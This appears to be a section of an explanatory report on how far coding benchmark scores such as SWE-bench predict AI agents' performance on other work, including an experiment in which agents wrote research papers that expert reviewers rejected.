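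Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study found a single general factor and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), mainly because the studies covered different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that common reporting practice underestimates how closely benchmarks are related, but they also found substantial noise in the rankings.

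### Why a ranking doesn't show that an agent can do a job

The rank correlation between two tests depends only on the order of the agents on each test. Suppose three agents score 70%, 80% and 90% at fixing bugs, and 1%, 2% and 3% at building whole programs. The rank correlation is 1, but none of the agents can be trusted to build a program.

A good bug-fixing score is therefore a reason to expect an agent to do better than its rivals at another job, but it doesn't show how often the agent will succeed. Estimating that success rate requires results from the job itself or a very similar one.

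Even the ranking of models is only moderately predictable from one test to another. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that the better of two models on one test is also better on another about 77% of the time. Some models rank very differently on different tests. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified in Willison's list, one point behind the leader. On DeepSWE, where people wrote new problems for existing projects instead of reusing old fixes, it solved 5%. GPT-5.5 solved 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The settings may have differed between the two tests, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

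A model's high score on a general scale doesn't guarantee the easier skills that we would take for granted in a person at the same level. A person who can repair a large program can almost certainly close an advertisement on a website, but the moving advertisement in OSWorld 2.0 is hard for models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty can't fit both.

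### Good engineering, rejected research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' competence carries over to work that has no checker. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data was built for.

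For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The papers weren't public, so it couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. When asked before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, so they underestimated the agents' engineering.

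The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the researchers' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and argued in its paper that no method of the kind it had tried could work. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

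AI reviewers kept telling the agents that the papers weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and the skills that the benchmark tests carried over to this project. But the agents lacked the judgement to decide which evidence would settle a question and when to abandon a plan. A SWE-bench task hardly tests that judgement, because someone has already chosen the problem and the tests determine when it is solved.

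Two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The scaffold's bug forced the agent's session to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same weaknesses, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they released the reviews and other materials so that others could check their interpretation.

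### How people read the scores

People who take high scores as strong evidence of progress point out that the best models also keep improving on new and harder tests. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 20 points on APEX-SWE, which includes building and connecting software systems, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). A nearly saturated benchmark can therefore understate progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* relays Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5's advantage grows on longer and more complex tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called the model the biggest improvement he had felt since Claude Opus 4.5, in remarks collected in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic and its staff have an interest in saying so, but Cherny also uses the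 models every day for real programming.

Sceptics reply that nobody needs a SWE-bench score for its own sake. The forum post *General capability* argues that a score of 100% doesn't imply mastery of software engineering, and that the relation between the score and the skill we care about could take almost any form. The same argument also counts against sceptics who take a score of zero as proof of complete inability, or slower gains near 100% as proof that progress is ending.

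Both sides can accept nearly all of the results above. The scores are good evidence that models have become much better at well-specified repairs, and the multilingual results show that the improvement extends beyond Python. The scores are much weaker evidence about work in which the agent has to choose the goal or judge the result. The harder disagreement is about how soon agents will learn to do such work.

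The research experiment gives some support to each side. Claude Opus 4.8's papers were better when it reasoned at length, but having Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold helped little. The AI reviewers consistently rejected the papers, which suggests that models may already be better at recognising weak research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use such reviewers to train models to do better research, and progress might be quick. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.
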